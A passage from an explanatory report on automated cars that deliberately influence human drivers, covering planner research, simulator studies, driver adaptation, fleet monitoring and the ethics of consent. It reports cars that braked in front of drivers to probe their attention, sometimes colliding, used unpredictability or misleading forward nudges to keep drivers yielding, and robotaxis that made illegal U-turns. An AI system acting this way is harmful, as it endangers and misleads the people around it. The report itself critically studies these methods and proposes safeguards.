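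The software can also get stuck on a poor plan. It improves a starting plan by small adjustments, so it may settle on one that no small change improves, even if a very different plan would be better. In tests in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), a long-horizon planner without a strategic layer could not overtake a human-driven car. It stayed behind the car however the researchers chose its starting plan, and whether or not it accounted for its influence on the driver. The paper adds a strategic calculation of how the longer encounter will develop, which guides the search toward better plans. The method also lets engineers set how much the planner relies on its model of the driver.

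Deliberately searching for failures is a useful safeguard. Sadigh's thesis describes software that looks for driver behavior that is close to what the learned model predicts but would still lead to a collision. A developer should be able to show an approver how far a driver can depart from the prediction before the plan becomes dangerous.

### What ten people did in a simulator

Sadigh tested the method on ten people, all with at least two years of driving experience. They used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a car shown from above on a screen. In the control runs, the automated car's reward function covered only ordinary goals such as avoiding collisions and keeping up its speed. In the other runs, it also included a term for the car's effect on the person. To slow someone down, for example, the researchers subtracted the square of that person's speed from the reward.

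| Effect the car was to produce | What the car did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the person down | Moved in front of them | People drove slower (F = 228.54, p < 0.0001) |
| Shift the person left or right | Occupied two lanes | People moved further left (p < 0.0001) or right (p < 0.001), as planned |
| Let the person cross an intersection first | Backed up slightly | More people crossed first (χ² = 106.41, p < 0.0001) |

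Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the added term had no effect. The method clearly worked on these ten people, although they did not slow down exactly as the model predicted. But the tests used many observations of the same few people, so the tiny p-values are not evidence that drivers in general would respond this way. They also don't measure the size of the effects.

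Whether people benefited depended on the car's goal. Those who crossed the intersection first saved time, while those whom the car slowed or pushed aside gained nothing. The study is also weak evidence about the risk, because a simulated crash hurts no one and people may have reacted more calmly than they would on a highway. There, a car that suddenly appears in front of them might make them brake much harder or swerve.

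### Testing whether a driver is paying attention

Since a distracted driver can turn a planned merge into a crash, it would help to know who is distracted. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, extended the method so that the car finds out by provoking a reaction. The planner keeps a probability for each type of driver and updates it after every observation:

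new probability ∝ old probability × chance that this type of driver would act this way

Suppose the car initially assigns a 50% probability to a driver being attentive. Seeing the driver go steadily barely changes this estimate, because attentive and distracted drivers both do that. But if the car edges into the driver's lane, perhaps 80% of attentive drivers would slow down, compared with only 20% of distracted ones. If the driver slows, the probability that they are attentive rises to 80%. The researchers add a bonus for gaining such information to the car's reward function and choose its weight by experiment.

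The thesis reports a test with eight people aged 21 to 26, who either paid attention to the road or played a game on a phone. The automated car identified their state more accurately when it edged into their lane, braked in front of them or inched into an intersection than when it watched passively. However, its estimates were too uncertain to justify pulling in front of someone. Averaged over both methods, it assigned a 66% probability of being attentive to drivers who were attentive and 34% to those who were distracted.

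The probing was also dangerous. Sadigh reports that the car's ordinary reward function was not enough to keep it safe, and that in some cases the car came dangerously close to the human-driven car or even collided with it. The car learned to back off from distracted drivers, but only after disturbing them, and they are the least able to cope with a surprise.

A car can probe a driver's intentions without threatening them. In one simulation, the car tested whether a driver meant to merge into its lane by slowing and shifting away to make room. A driver who wanted to merge began to move over, which revealed their intention and let them merge sooner. If they had not noticed, they would have lost nothing. An approver could reasonably accept this much more readily than braking in front of people.

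A chapter in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020) describes the influencing moves as "more assertive, more efficient, and in many settings safer." The two user studies support "more assertive" better than "safer." They show that the car could change what people did and learn something about them, but they involved too few people, in too simple a simulator, to establish that the moves make roads safer.

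### Rearranging traffic to fit more cars on the road

The method can also serve goals that benefit traffic as a whole. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* starts from the fact that automated cars that communicate with one another can follow closely, in a group known as a platoon. If human drivers separate them, they have to keep a normal distance. The average length of road per vehicle is:

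- random order: L + h − A² × (h − g)
- all automated cars together: L + h − A × (h − g)

L is the length of a car, h is the normal gap, g is the short gap between two automated cars, and A is the automated share of traffic. If the cars are in random order, two neighboring cars can use the short gap only when both are automated, which has probability A².

With L = 4, h = 30 and g = 11 meters, and half the cars automated, each vehicle takes up on average 29.25 meters in random order and 24.5 meters in the best order. Sorting the vehicles lets 19% more of them fit on the road, close to the paper's maximum of 20% for these distances. But if only 5% of the cars are automated, the gain is less than 3%, so the plan would do little in the early years, when automated cars are rare.

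To sort the vehicles, the automated cars first move into the lanes the plan assigns them. Each car in an automated-only lane then checks for a human driver behind it and, if there is one, slows down until that driver loses patience and moves right. The automated cars left in the mixed lane then form platoons, sometimes by pulling in front of human drivers and relying on them to make room.

The researchers simulated 20 vehicles on two lanes, with no real people. Capacity rose, but with a high share of automated cars it fell further short of the theoretical maximum, partly because each car planned around only one driver at a time. The results do not cover hard braking or near-crashes. The automated cars slowed sharply each time they tried to move a driver, and on a busy highway each slowdown could start a stop-and-go wave.

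Everyone on the road could gain from the extra capacity, and the gain could be large in congestion. Under a standard formula for travel time, 20% more capacity cuts the delay from congestion by about half. But the burden of the sorting falls on the human drivers, since the automated cars slow them down and push them out of lanes they chose. A road authority could instead clear a lane with a sign. Drivers would then know what was happening, and nobody would have to brake in front of them.

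### Setting a target for another driver's behavior

If influencing the driver is one of several goals in a reward function, the planner may abandon it when it interferes too much with the others. *An Optimal Control Framework for Influencing Human Driving Behavior in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* instead makes the desired behavior a constraint that the car has to satisfy. The idea comes from work on robot dogs that herd sheep away from a protected area.

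To keep a driver below 30 m/s, for example, they define ψ = 30 − driver's speed, which must not be negative. The mathematical tool, a control barrier function, requires at every moment that

rate of change of ψ ≥ −p × ψ

where p sets how quickly the driver has to comply. If the driver is doing 35 m/s and p is 0.2, ψ is −5 and has to rise by at least 1 each second, so the driver has to slow at 1 m/s² or more. At 32 m/s, slowing at 0.4 m/s² is enough. The software uses a car-following model to work out how the automated car must drive to produce that response, then picks the option that requires the least acceleration and braking from the automated car. Effort or discomfort on the driver's side counts for nothing unless the engineers add a further constraint.

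The researchers tried this on a simulated tailgater. The automated car was meant to get the driver behind it to leave more room, go slower, and accelerate and brake more gently. In 100 trials, the driver's motion was significantly less jerky than when the automated car drove normally (p < 0.01). If real tailgaters responded this way, both cars would be safer. But the simulated tailgater follows a formula and cannot get angry. A real one might take the slowing as a provocation and move closer or overtake dangerously.

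They also simulated a three-lane highway, where up to three automated cars worked together to move a driver into a lane that suited the driver's preferred speed. Across 100 trials, average speed rose significantly and drivers got closer to the speeds they wanted. The evidence is limited because the researchers compared the end of each two-minute trial with its start, not with two minutes of ordinary driving. After the sorting, each automated car also aimed for the highest speed that any human driver in its lane preferred, which could be as high as about 40 m/s (89 mph). Some of the gain may therefore have come from the automated cars driving faster.

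Both tests were simulations in which the software was given the parameters of each driver's behavior, apart from some random variation. The researchers also assumed the car could always satisfy the constraints. A real driver may not respond at all, so a developer would have to specify when the car should stop trying to influence them. Without such a limit, a car that fails to slow someone down could respond by driving more aggressively.

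### Finding a driver's preferred speed, then blocking the lane

Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, consider a driver stuck behind an automated car on a two-lane highway. The driver wants to go faster but does not think of changing lanes. From the automated car, a driver following at 20 m/s looks much like one who wants to drive at 20 m/s.

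The automated car therefore alternates between five seconds of observation and five seconds of probing. It starts with 30 possible values for the driver's preferred speed, all equally likely, and picks the moves that it predicts will change those probabilities most. In the simulation, the driver's preferred speed was 25 m/s. After 50 seconds, the probing car's best estimate was 23.6 m/s, while that of a car that only observed was 19.9 m/s.

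Because the estimate was above a cutoff of 23 m/s, the automated car waited until it approached the widest gap in the next lane and then braked in front of the driver, who changed lanes. The driver's speed rose by 20%. The vehicles in the other lane had to accelerate and brake in response, changing speed by a total of about 15.7 m/s per vehicle on average. Wang and colleagues suggest that other automated cars could smooth out this disturbance.

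The driver gains here, according to the software's estimate of what they want. But the automated car caused much of the problem by driving at 20 m/s in front of someone who preferred 25. It could have sped up or moved over, which would have served the driver without making them brake. Blocking is also risky if the estimate is wrong or the driver changes lanes in a hurry without checking for traffic. Whether a driver's benefit can justify blocking them is a question of consent as well as safety.

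The other example is easier to defend. Both cars are in a lane that is about to end, and the gaps in the next lane are too short for the human driver. The automated car estimates how much room the driver likes, merges first, and slows to open a gap of that size. By probing, the car estimated 48 meters, compared with 109 meters from observation alone. The real average at that speed on one California highway is about 42 meters. With the better estimate, the vehicles already in the next lane had to accelerate and brake 38% less.

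This driver gets a gap that they can use or ignore, and they don't have to fear a collision to accept it. The traffic behind the automated car still has to slow down. Both examples are simulations without real people, and they assume that a driver's preferences stay the same throughout.

### Matching a nudge to the driver's trust

Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025), in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, try to influence what a driver believes. They argue that the leader-follower methods can seem manipulative and tend to lose their effect over repeated encounters. They instead use "Bayesian persuasion", an idea from economics in which you announce how you will signal so that a rational listener can take this into account.

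An automated car and a driver reach an intersection together. The driver thinks there is a 20% chance that the car will go, and can either drive straight through or wait until the way is clear. The driver's scores are:

| | Car goes | Car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Driver goes straight through | −3 | 1 |
| Driver waits until it is clear | 0 | −1 |

Waiting becomes the better choice once the driver puts the chance that the car will go at 40% or more. The car can raise that estimate by nudging forward, and a longer nudge is more convincing. A driver who only partly trusts the signal gives it less weight:

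belief = (1 − trust) × original belief + trust × belief if the signal were fully trusted

With trust at 0.6, the signal must be strong enough to bring a fully trusting driver to 53%, because 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 53% = 40%. In the simulation, this takes a nudge of 1.64 distance units. If trust is below 0.25, no nudge is long enough, and the car should yield.

This method also depends on how much the driver fears a collision. If the driver scored a crash at −1.5 instead of −3, the car could persuade them only if their trust was at least 0.46, so the most reckless drivers would be the hardest to influence.

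Peng and colleagues simulated eight automated and eight human-driven cars for an hour on a figure-eight track. Without nudges, there were no collisions, but the automated cars always had to yield. With nudges of the right size, there were also no collisions, and the human drivers waited until it was clear in 38% of encounters. When the software wrongly assumed full trust, its nudge of 1.45 units raised the driver's estimate to only 32%, so the driver went. The automated car also went whenever it had planned to, and 20% of encounters ended in a collision.

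Calling the signal "transparent" overstates how open it is. To persuade as many drivers as possible to wait, a car that plans to stop also nudges forward about 22% of the time. In 100 encounters, the car would nudge in all 20 where it planned to go and in about 17 of the 80 where it planned to stop. Nearly half of the nudges would therefore come from a car that was about to stop, and drivers who waited for it would lose time unnecessarily. Peng and colleagues regard this as honest because the policy is public. But few drivers are likely to have read a manufacturer's signaling policy, and to most of them a car rolling forward looks as if it is about to go.

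The collisions in the simulation happened because the software treated the nudge as successful and drove the car into the intersection without checking whether the driver was waiting. Requiring that check is a simpler remedy than improving the estimate of trust. An approver should require any influence-aware planner to confirm that the driver has yielded before the car enters the space it needs, and to keep a safe way out if the driver has not. This would rule out pulling in ahead in the merge example, because the driver there slows only after the car is already in the way.

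## Checking whether the influence lasts

Most experiments on targeted influence measure how people respond to an automated car they have little experience with. On a daily commute, those people would repeatedly encounter cars running the same software and learn what the cars do when someone refuses to yield.

The merge example from the previous section shows how learning could undo the influence. The driver in the next lane does better by holding their speed if they put the chance that the car will pull in below 5%. Suppose the car always backs off when a driver holds firm, as a safe car should, and a driver estimates the chance as:

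(times the car pulled in anyway + 1) ÷ (times the driver saw someone hold firm + 2)

A driver with no experience of the car puts the chance that it won't back off at 50%, and slows down. If the driver regards a crash as 20 times as bad as slowing down, seeing the car back off 19 times lowers that estimate to 4.8%, and the driver holds their speed from then on. A bolder driver who regards a crash as only five times as bad needs four such encounters, so the people who fear a collision least would be the first to stop yielding.

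### Twelve encounters with the same car

In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb and colleagues tested whether people learn in this way. Their simulated car used the leader-follower planner. Its reward function favored slowing the person down and subtracted 10 points for a collision. In the planner's model, the person lost 100 points for a collision, so the method relied mainly on the person to avoid one.

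Each participant met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout. The 45 online participants watched an animation of how each encounter began, then chose from a menu whether to yield or try to pass. Another ten people drove in person with a steering wheel and pedals. Everyone earned points for making progress, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. The drivers first practiced without automated cars until they consistently reached expert-level scores, so that later improvement would not just come from getting used to the simulator.

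The table compares each group's last encounter with its first.

| Setting | Online: passed the car more often | In person: got further along the road |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | Yes (Z = −4.58, p < 0.001) | Yes (t = −2.4, p < 0.05) |
| Intersection | Yes (Z = −3.84, p < 0.001) | Yes (t = −3.1, p < 0.05) |
| Roundabout | No clear change (Z = −1.16, p = 0.25) | Yes (t = −5.6, p < 0.001) |
| All three | Yes (Z = −5.80, p < 0.001) | Yes (t = −5.95, p < 0.001) |

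Z and t measure how clearly a change stands out from the variation between people, not how large the change is. The overall in-person result also treats ten people in three settings as 30 separate cases, so the individual rows are safer to rely on. In the online roundabout, people rarely yielded even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way, so the car's influence had little room to decline.

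The online participants came to ignore the car's moves, while the in-person drivers learned to anticipate and avoid them. Learning might be slower on a real road, where a mistake can injure someone and drivers may not recognize the car. But a fleet running the same software gives people many chances to learn. A commuter who met one of its cars every workday would have 12 encounters in less than three weeks.

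The car in the experiment was meant to slow people who earned points for getting ahead, so they had good reason to find a way around it. The experiment doesn't show that people would learn to resist a car that makes room for them.

### A model of how the driver changes

The leader-follower planner assumes that a driver will always react to the same move in the same way. Sagheb and colleagues replace this assumption with a model that has two hidden quantities. The first, z, is the driver's current strategy, such as defensive or aggressive driving. The second, φ, is the set of rules by which the driver changes strategy:

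driver's action = π(situation, z)

next z = g(situation, both cars' actions, z, φ)

next φ = G(situation, both cars' actions, φ)

Earlier methods leave out the third line, so they treat a driver's rule, such as "slow down when the car merges," as fixed. In the new model, repeated merging can change that rule to "speed up when the car merges."

The software observes where the cars are but has to infer z and φ from how the person drives, much as the probing planner inferred whether a driver was attentive. It chooses moves for their effect on both the current encounter and later ones. This kind of problem is called a mixed-observability Markov decision process.

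One of the researchers' simulations shows why looking ahead helps. The simulated driver normally yielded, but began to act as the leader once the automated car had merged in front in more than three of the last six encounters. Merging every time would trigger this change at the fourth merge, but a planner could merge in half of the encounters indefinitely without triggering it. Over 100 encounters, the new planner slowed the driver more than the leader-follower planner did and caused fewer collisions.

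However, a collision in this simulation also made the driver defensive again. A planner that looks far enough ahead could therefore gain future influence from a crash, so an approver should check that the penalty for crashing outweighs that gain.

These simulated drivers adapted only in ways the researchers had programmed. More generally, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that popular traffic simulators usually move the surrounding cars by simple rules or replay recorded trips. Rule-based models reproduce human adaptation poorly, and a replayed driver cannot learn. Simulation alone therefore can't show that the influence will last.

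Sagheb and colleagues also tested the new planner on 20 college-age people. Each person had 30 encounters on a highway and 30 at an intersection with each of three planners: the new one, the leader-follower planner, and the leader-follower planner with random noise added to the car's movements. All three influenced people at first, but only the new planner still did so at the end. People made less progress with it than with either of the others (p < 0.001). At the intersection, it also had fewer collisions than both, but on the highway it had about as many as the noisy planner (p = 0.87).

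Thirty encounters are more than most studies cover, but far fewer than a driver would have in a year of commuting. The car also interacted with only one person at a time. Every additional driver adds more hidden quantities, and Sagheb and colleagues regard influencing several people at once as an open problem.

### Keeping influence by being hard to predict

In a survey after the driving test, participants rated the new planner as harder to predict than the other two and felt they had to change their own driving more. Random noise did not have the same effect, probably because the car's plan was still obvious despite the wobbling.

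In an experiment with a drone, the researchers made unpredictability an explicit goal. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to collect blocks and build a tower while the drone repeatedly crossed their path. The ordinary drone backed up whenever a person came within a fixed distance. The other drone had an extra term in its reward function:

reward = forward speed − collision penalty + λ × (the person's uncertainty about the drone's goal)

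The number λ sets how much weight uncertainty gets. In practice, the second drone switched at random between backing up early and holding its course until the person was close. Over 25 crossings with each drone, the second spent much less time backing up than the ordinary one (t = 13.02, p < 0.001).

This is weaker evidence about lasting influence than it appears. The ordinary drone backed up more in its last eight crossings than in its first eight, as one would expect if people had learned its rule, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The time spent backing up also depends on the drone's rule, so it isn't purely a measure of how people behaved.

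In the merge example, unpredictability could keep drivers yielding, but it would put those who don't yield at risk. Suppose that when a driver holds firm, the car pulls in anyway one time in ten. Experienced drivers would come to estimate the chance of this at about 10%, which is above the 5% threshold, so they would keep yielding. But anyone who did hold firm would have a one in ten chance of facing a car that will not back off. The safeguard from the previous section rules this out, because it requires the car to confirm that the driver has yielded before entering the space.

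A car that always backs off can pressure drivers only while they don't know that it will. Telling the public when the car pushes and when it yields would make the influence easier to accept, but it would also tell drivers how to defeat it. Making the car harder to anticipate preserves the influence, but drivers need to anticipate other cars to avoid hitting them. An approver should therefore not accept unpredictability as a way to preserve influence on public roads.

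The conflict is much weaker when the car offers the driver something useful. A driver who wants to merge has no obvious reason to refuse a gap after learning that the car opened it on purpose. None of these studies tested whether such help keeps working, but its effect doesn't depend on the driver misjudging the car.

### How wave damping can wear off

Wave damping works without persuading the driver behind, who cannot drive through the controlled car. When that car slows, the physical effect is much the same at the hundredth encounter as at the first, even if how the controller works has been published.

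Drivers can still learn to use the gap in front of the car. In the earlier example, two cut-ins delayed everyone behind by 2.5 seconds, or 1.25 seconds per cut-in. If commuters discover that a certain kind of car always leaves room, and cut-ins rise to six per trip, the delay grows to 7.5 seconds. Cut-ins also reduce the smoothing, because three cars that each take up 25 meters would leave only 5 of the 80 extra meters the controlled car needed to absorb the wave.

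Other drivers may learn to overtake the controlled car, and their lane changes can start new traffic waves. Calmer drivers would tend to stay behind the car, as may have happened in Nashville, so measurements taken behind it could improve over the months even while its effect on traffic as a whole declined.

Drivers who cannot overtake may follow too closely. At 20 m/s, a driver who shortens the time gap from two seconds to one has 20 meters less to react and has to brake harder when the controlled car slows.

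The Nashville test could hardly have revealed such changes, because it lasted only five mornings and the cars looked ordinary. In a permanent service, commuters would only have to notice that cars of a certain make, or with certain equipment on the roof, leave large gaps, even if they didn't know the cars were automated.

### What drivers do around automated vehicles

Human-factors researchers call it behavioral adaptation when people change what they do in ways that cancel a system's intended benefits. *Mitigating undesirable emergent behavior arising between driver and semi-automated vehicle* (Melman, Beckers and Abbink, 2020) describes drivers who started to speed when their steering wheel helped them keep to their lane, which canceled the safety benefit. When the researchers reduced the help above the speed limit, drivers settled at around the limit. A cap on the gap ahead of a wave-damping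 car might work similarly, since a smaller gap gives other drivers less reason to cut in.

The evidence on drivers of other cars is mixed. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) reviews several field experiments. In one, drivers followed an automated car differently only when they could recognize it. In another, 18 participants accepted smaller gaps and kept shorter headways around automated cars, but their car-following behavior did not differ significantly. If recognition matters, labeling automated cars could change how other drivers respond to them.

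Chung and colleagues also analyzed 7,636 lane changes recorded by cars from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. They sorted drivers into cooperative and uncooperative groups and found that the automated cars were more often cooperative, both when changing lanes and when someone moved in ahead of them. When they simulated repeated encounters using payoffs estimated from the recordings, cooperation increased over time, whatever the share of automated cars.

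Different payoffs may explain why that result seems to contradict the driving experiments. Sagheb and colleagues gave the car and the person conflicting goals, whereas the Waymo recordings contained few situations in which a driver gained by being uncooperative in a way that left the group worse off. The driver changing lanes faced such a situation in about 4% of lane changes, and the driver behind in about 11%. What people learn probably depends on whether they benefit from yielding. The rise in cooperation was also predicted in simulation, not observed on the road.

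The most direct road evidence comes from *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026), which compares 706 cases in which a human driver cut in ahead of a Waymo car with 3,172 in which one cut in ahead of another human driver.

| | Ahead of a Waymo car | Ahead of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap on entry | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
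| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median slowdown of the car behind | 2.4 km/h | 1.4 km/h |

People accepted a typical gap two meters shorter ahead of the automated car, and a similar difference remained among cars traveling at comparable speeds. But they took the shortest gaps less often. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that some drivers may exploit a car they expect to give way, while others may have correctly judged that it brakes reliably and needs less room.

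The speed of the cars cutting in is doubtful evidence of exploitation, though the researchers consider it a sign. These cars were typically 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo car, compared with 3.8 km/h faster than a human-driven one. A faster car pulls away after it enters, so the gap behind it grows and a shorter initial gap is less dangerous. The automated car also leaves more room, which may affect which gaps people take.

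Alhuraish and colleagues published in 2026, but their data come mostly from Waymo software that predates 2021, according to *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025). Each clip lasts at most 20 seconds, so it cannot show how a driver changes over repeated encounters. Zhang, Chung and colleagues also compared the clips with 2023 helicopter footage of robotaxis in Phoenix and found that the clips contained too few short headways and abrupt slowdowns. The cut-in study therefore shows that people treated an early robotaxi differently, but not whether they had learned to do so or still do.

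Alhuraish and colleagues also ask whether automated cars should vary their behavior somewhat so that people cannot exploit them. This is the same strategy as the drone's and has the same drawback, even if the car uses it only to protect its own space.

Some studies find no adaptation. In the November 2026 simulator study of 63 drivers near automated trucks, people did not change the gaps they kept behind cars or trucks. Chen and colleagues also found that the share of trucks had no clear effect on the rate of near-collisions with the vehicle ahead (p = 0.98) or on the drivers' reported workload.

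Earlier simulator studies found that people shortened their own gaps after driving beside closely spaced automated vehicles. Chen and colleagues suggest that their trucks may not have had this effect because the trucks kept fairly long gaps and traveled in short groups. The study's four drives took place within about 46 minutes, which is too short to rule out adaptation over months.

Even in that time, people's driving changed in ways unrelated to the share of trucks. With each drive, the average time gap shrank by 0.13 seconds and speed near the ramps rose by 0.32 m/s, probably because people were getting used to the simulator. Chen and colleagues had randomized the order of the drives, so they could separate this trend from the effect of the trucks, which a simple before-and-after comparison could not have done.

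### Robotaxis that became more assertive

Developers change their cars too. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, says the company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive." In an extract from the article on the website Human Progress, Ludwick explains that cars that are too passive become disruptive, and that Waymo needed more assertive ones to expand in San Francisco's busy traffic.

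A pedestrian told the newspaper that a Waymo car started accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it. He guessed that the company had made the programming more aggressive. WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), a radio interview with the article's reporter, also mentions abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns.

These anecdotes don't show how drivers responded or that Waymo set out to influence anyone in particular. But they illustrate a problem for anyone monitoring a fleet. If people have learned that a car always waits, an update that makes it go sooner will make their expectations wrong. Any update that changes how assertively a car drives should therefore count as a new launch, with a new round of measurements.

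### What to measure, and when to withdraw the system

An approver should require measurements for at least a month before launch, throughout the first month, and again after three, six and twelve months. The table gives a starting point for a wave-damping fleet or a targeted system. No study has established the right limits, so the approver and the developer should agree on them before launch.

| What to measure | Warning sign |
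|---|---|
| How often drivers yield, and how close the car comes to them first | Fewer drivers yield, or the car has to come closer to get the same response |
| How often drivers speed up to block the car | A steady rise after the first month |
| Cut-ins and overtakes per kilometer | A rise that ordinary cars on the same road don't experience |
| Time that drivers spend less than one second behind the car | More than behind ordinary cars |
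| Travel time, speed variation and fuel per kilometer across all lanes | Less than half of the benefit at launch |
| Hard braking and near-crashes around the car | More than around ordinary cars, beyond what chance would explain |

For a targeted system, the yielding rate alone is a misleading measure of whether the influence has lasted. If 80% of drivers yield both at launch and a year later, but the car now pulls in with 10 meters to spare instead of 15, it is getting the same result by taking more risk.

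An operator of wave-damping cars can track the current benefit by continuing to switch the controller off on randomly chosen mornings. This doesn't show everything drivers have learned, because someone who has learned to cut in ahead of these cars will probably do so whether the controller is on or off. To detect that habit, the operator also needs the measurements from before launch and measurements from a similar road that the fleet doesn't use.

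Roadside cameras cannot easily show whether a driver is meeting the fleet for the first time or the fiftieth. The developer could instead ask regular commuters for permission to record their driving for a year. Following the same people matters because drivers differ so much from one another. In the truck study, stable differences between drivers accounted for 52% to 61% of the variation in the main driving measures, while the experimental conditions and the order of the drives together accounted for no more than 10%.

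The number of encounters needed to detect a change in how often people yield is roughly:

encounters in each period = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ (change to detect)²

To detect a fall in the average yielding rate from 80% to 70%, the developer needs about 300 encounters at launch and 300 later. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 1,100 in each period. The developer needs more encounters if the same few drivers account for many of them.

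If a targeted move leads to a collision, or to a near-crash in which the driver avoided a collision only by swerving or braking hard, the developer should turn off that type of move across the whole fleet until it finds the cause, without waiting for statistics. Near-crashes in general are better judged by comparing the fleet's rate with that of ordinary cars. If ordinary cars have 100 near-crashes over a certain distance, the fleet would need about 130 over the same distance before chance became an unlikely explanation. If the fleet reaches that number, the operator should suspend the system.

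A fading benefit is less urgent. If it falls below the agreed minimum at two checks in a row, the operator should withdraw the system, because other drivers would be bearing its burdens for too little in return. The developer should need a new approval to restore the effect by making the cars pushier, because that would be a different system.

A recent case offers a model for the conditions of return. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's freeway driving on November 11, 2026, after Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones. The company then paused freeway rides in every market. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), similar incidents in May had led to a restriction and corrective steps, but the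 problem came back. The new restriction stays in place until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action.

The case concerned construction zones, but the same condition suits a system that influences drivers. Before returning the system to general use after a software fix, the developer should have to show, in a limited trial with people who already know the cars, that the warning sign has gone. Measurements should also continue while the system is off, since drivers who learned to cut in or tailgate around the cars may keep doing so after the cars have left the road.

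## Judging whether the influence is permissible without consent

Participants in the experiments in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* gave written consent before simulated cars tried to slow them down. Drivers on a public road would encounter the same software in real cars without being asked. In medicine or research, a lack of consent is often enough to rule out an intervention, but it can't be enough on a road, because the same objection would apply to anyone who brakes early or squeezes into a lane. An approver therefore has to distinguish influence that drivers must tolerate from influence they may refuse.

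### Why a car cannot ask everyone first

An encounter on a highway is usually over before a driver could read a request for consent. Asking in advance would not help much with wave damping, because the controlled car slows either everyone behind it or no one. Suppose 5% of drivers refuse, and the car must stop smoothing traffic whenever one of them is among the 24 drivers behind it. The car could then smooth traffic only 29% of the time, and a small minority would have decided for everyone else.

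The excuse that consent is impractical is much weaker for targeted influence. Software that can single out a driver can also exempt any driver whose car transmits a refusal, for example. An opt-out protects only people who know about the system, but a developer who calls consent impractical should have to explain why even an opt-out is impractical.

Telling people about a system doesn't guarantee that they understand it, either. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) examine this problem for social robots in *Knowledge Isn't Power*. They note that a patient may agree to a "tissue removal" without realizing that the surgeon will take out an entire organ. They also describe an experiment in which people could quit a dull task at any time, yet nearly half kept going when a robot urged them to. A car exerts less social pressure than a talking robot, but its software is just as obscure. A notice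 that a vehicle "supports efficient traffic" would not tell drivers that it may brake in front of them to test whether they are paying attention.

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) proposes a stricter principle, that without informed consent, nobody should act in a way they must rationally believe will conflict with another person's ethical plans. Whether an act breaks this rule depends on the other person's plan. In the paper's example, someone plans to cross the street to catch a bus if no cars are coming. Pulling that person out of the path of an unnoticed car does not violate their autonomy, because they never planned to cross in front of one.

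Most drivers likewise plan to travel at a certain speed if the traffic ahead allows it. A car that slows down to absorb a traffic wave doesn't conflict with that plan, since the traffic ahead is slow anyway. The excuse is less convincing when the automated car creates the obstacle to change what the driver does, because in the street example the danger was already there. If creating an obstacle were enough to make a driver's plan no longer apply, nobody could wrong a driver by getting in the way.

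### Tacit consent, hypothetical consent and public approval

The 17th-century philosopher John Locke held that people tacitly consent to obey a government's laws by being in its territory, even by "barely travelling freely on the highway." Essential Scholars (2022) quotes this passage and then questions it. If Locke was right, driving on a public road might itself count as agreeing to what happens there.

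Using a road is an imperfect sign of consent, notes from Pomona College explain, because people may do such ordinary things for any number of reasons. The notes also set out two objections that David Hume made in 1748. First, people do not consent to something by going along with it if they think they have no choice. Second, a poor peasant does not consent by staying in a country he cannot afford to leave, any more than a man "carried on board while asleep" consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea. Both objections apply to commuters, since drivers who don't know that a car is influencing them don't know there is anything to accept, and many have no other way to get to work.

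Locke's argument would also establish less than a fleet operator needs. The *Second Treatise of Government* argues that people passing through a territory must obey its laws, but a carmaker's software is not a law. Using the road does plausibly show that a driver accepts ordinary traffic, in which other people brake, merge and make mistakes. That acceptance covers a car that leaves a moderate gap and slows gently, but not one that brakes to test somebody's attention.

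Another substitute is hypothetical consent, the idea that influence is acceptable if well-informed people would agree to it. The fairest test is what they would accept before knowing whether they will be in the controlled car, behind it or on the ramp. Most people would probably agree to cars that open gaps for merging drivers, since nearly everyone has to merge sometimes. They would be more divided about losing two seconds per mile to save fuel, as in the Nashville simulations, because they value their time differently.

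People who would have agreed to the influence still haven't consented to it, and a developer can easily imagine that the public would like its product. A survey that described the system honestly and included people who use the affected ramps every day would be a better guide. If most people opposed the system, that would be a good reason to stop, though majority support would not amount to consent from everyone else.

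Approval by a public body is the most promising of these substitutes for consent. It gives the people affected somebody to hold responsible. Locke held that legitimate rulers must act for the public good and through "promulgated standing laws," not improvised decrees. For a fleet, this means that the rules on influencing other drivers must be public and the operator cannot change them overnight with a software update.

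Locke's conditions also limit what an authority can approve. It could reasonably ask everyone to lose a few seconds to reduce congestion, but it could not justify endangering a few drivers so that a carmaker's passengers arrive sooner.

### What can make influence wrong

*SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) collects the common reasons for thinking that influence is unethical. It defines influence broadly, as one agent's action causing a change in another, and treats it as acceptable unless some property makes it wrong. The name stands for secrecy, harm, agency, privacy and exogeneity, which means serving interests other than those of the person influenced. The table applies this list to driving.

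| Reason for concern | What it could mean on the road |
|---|---|
| Secrecy | The driver doesn't know that the car chose its move to affect them |
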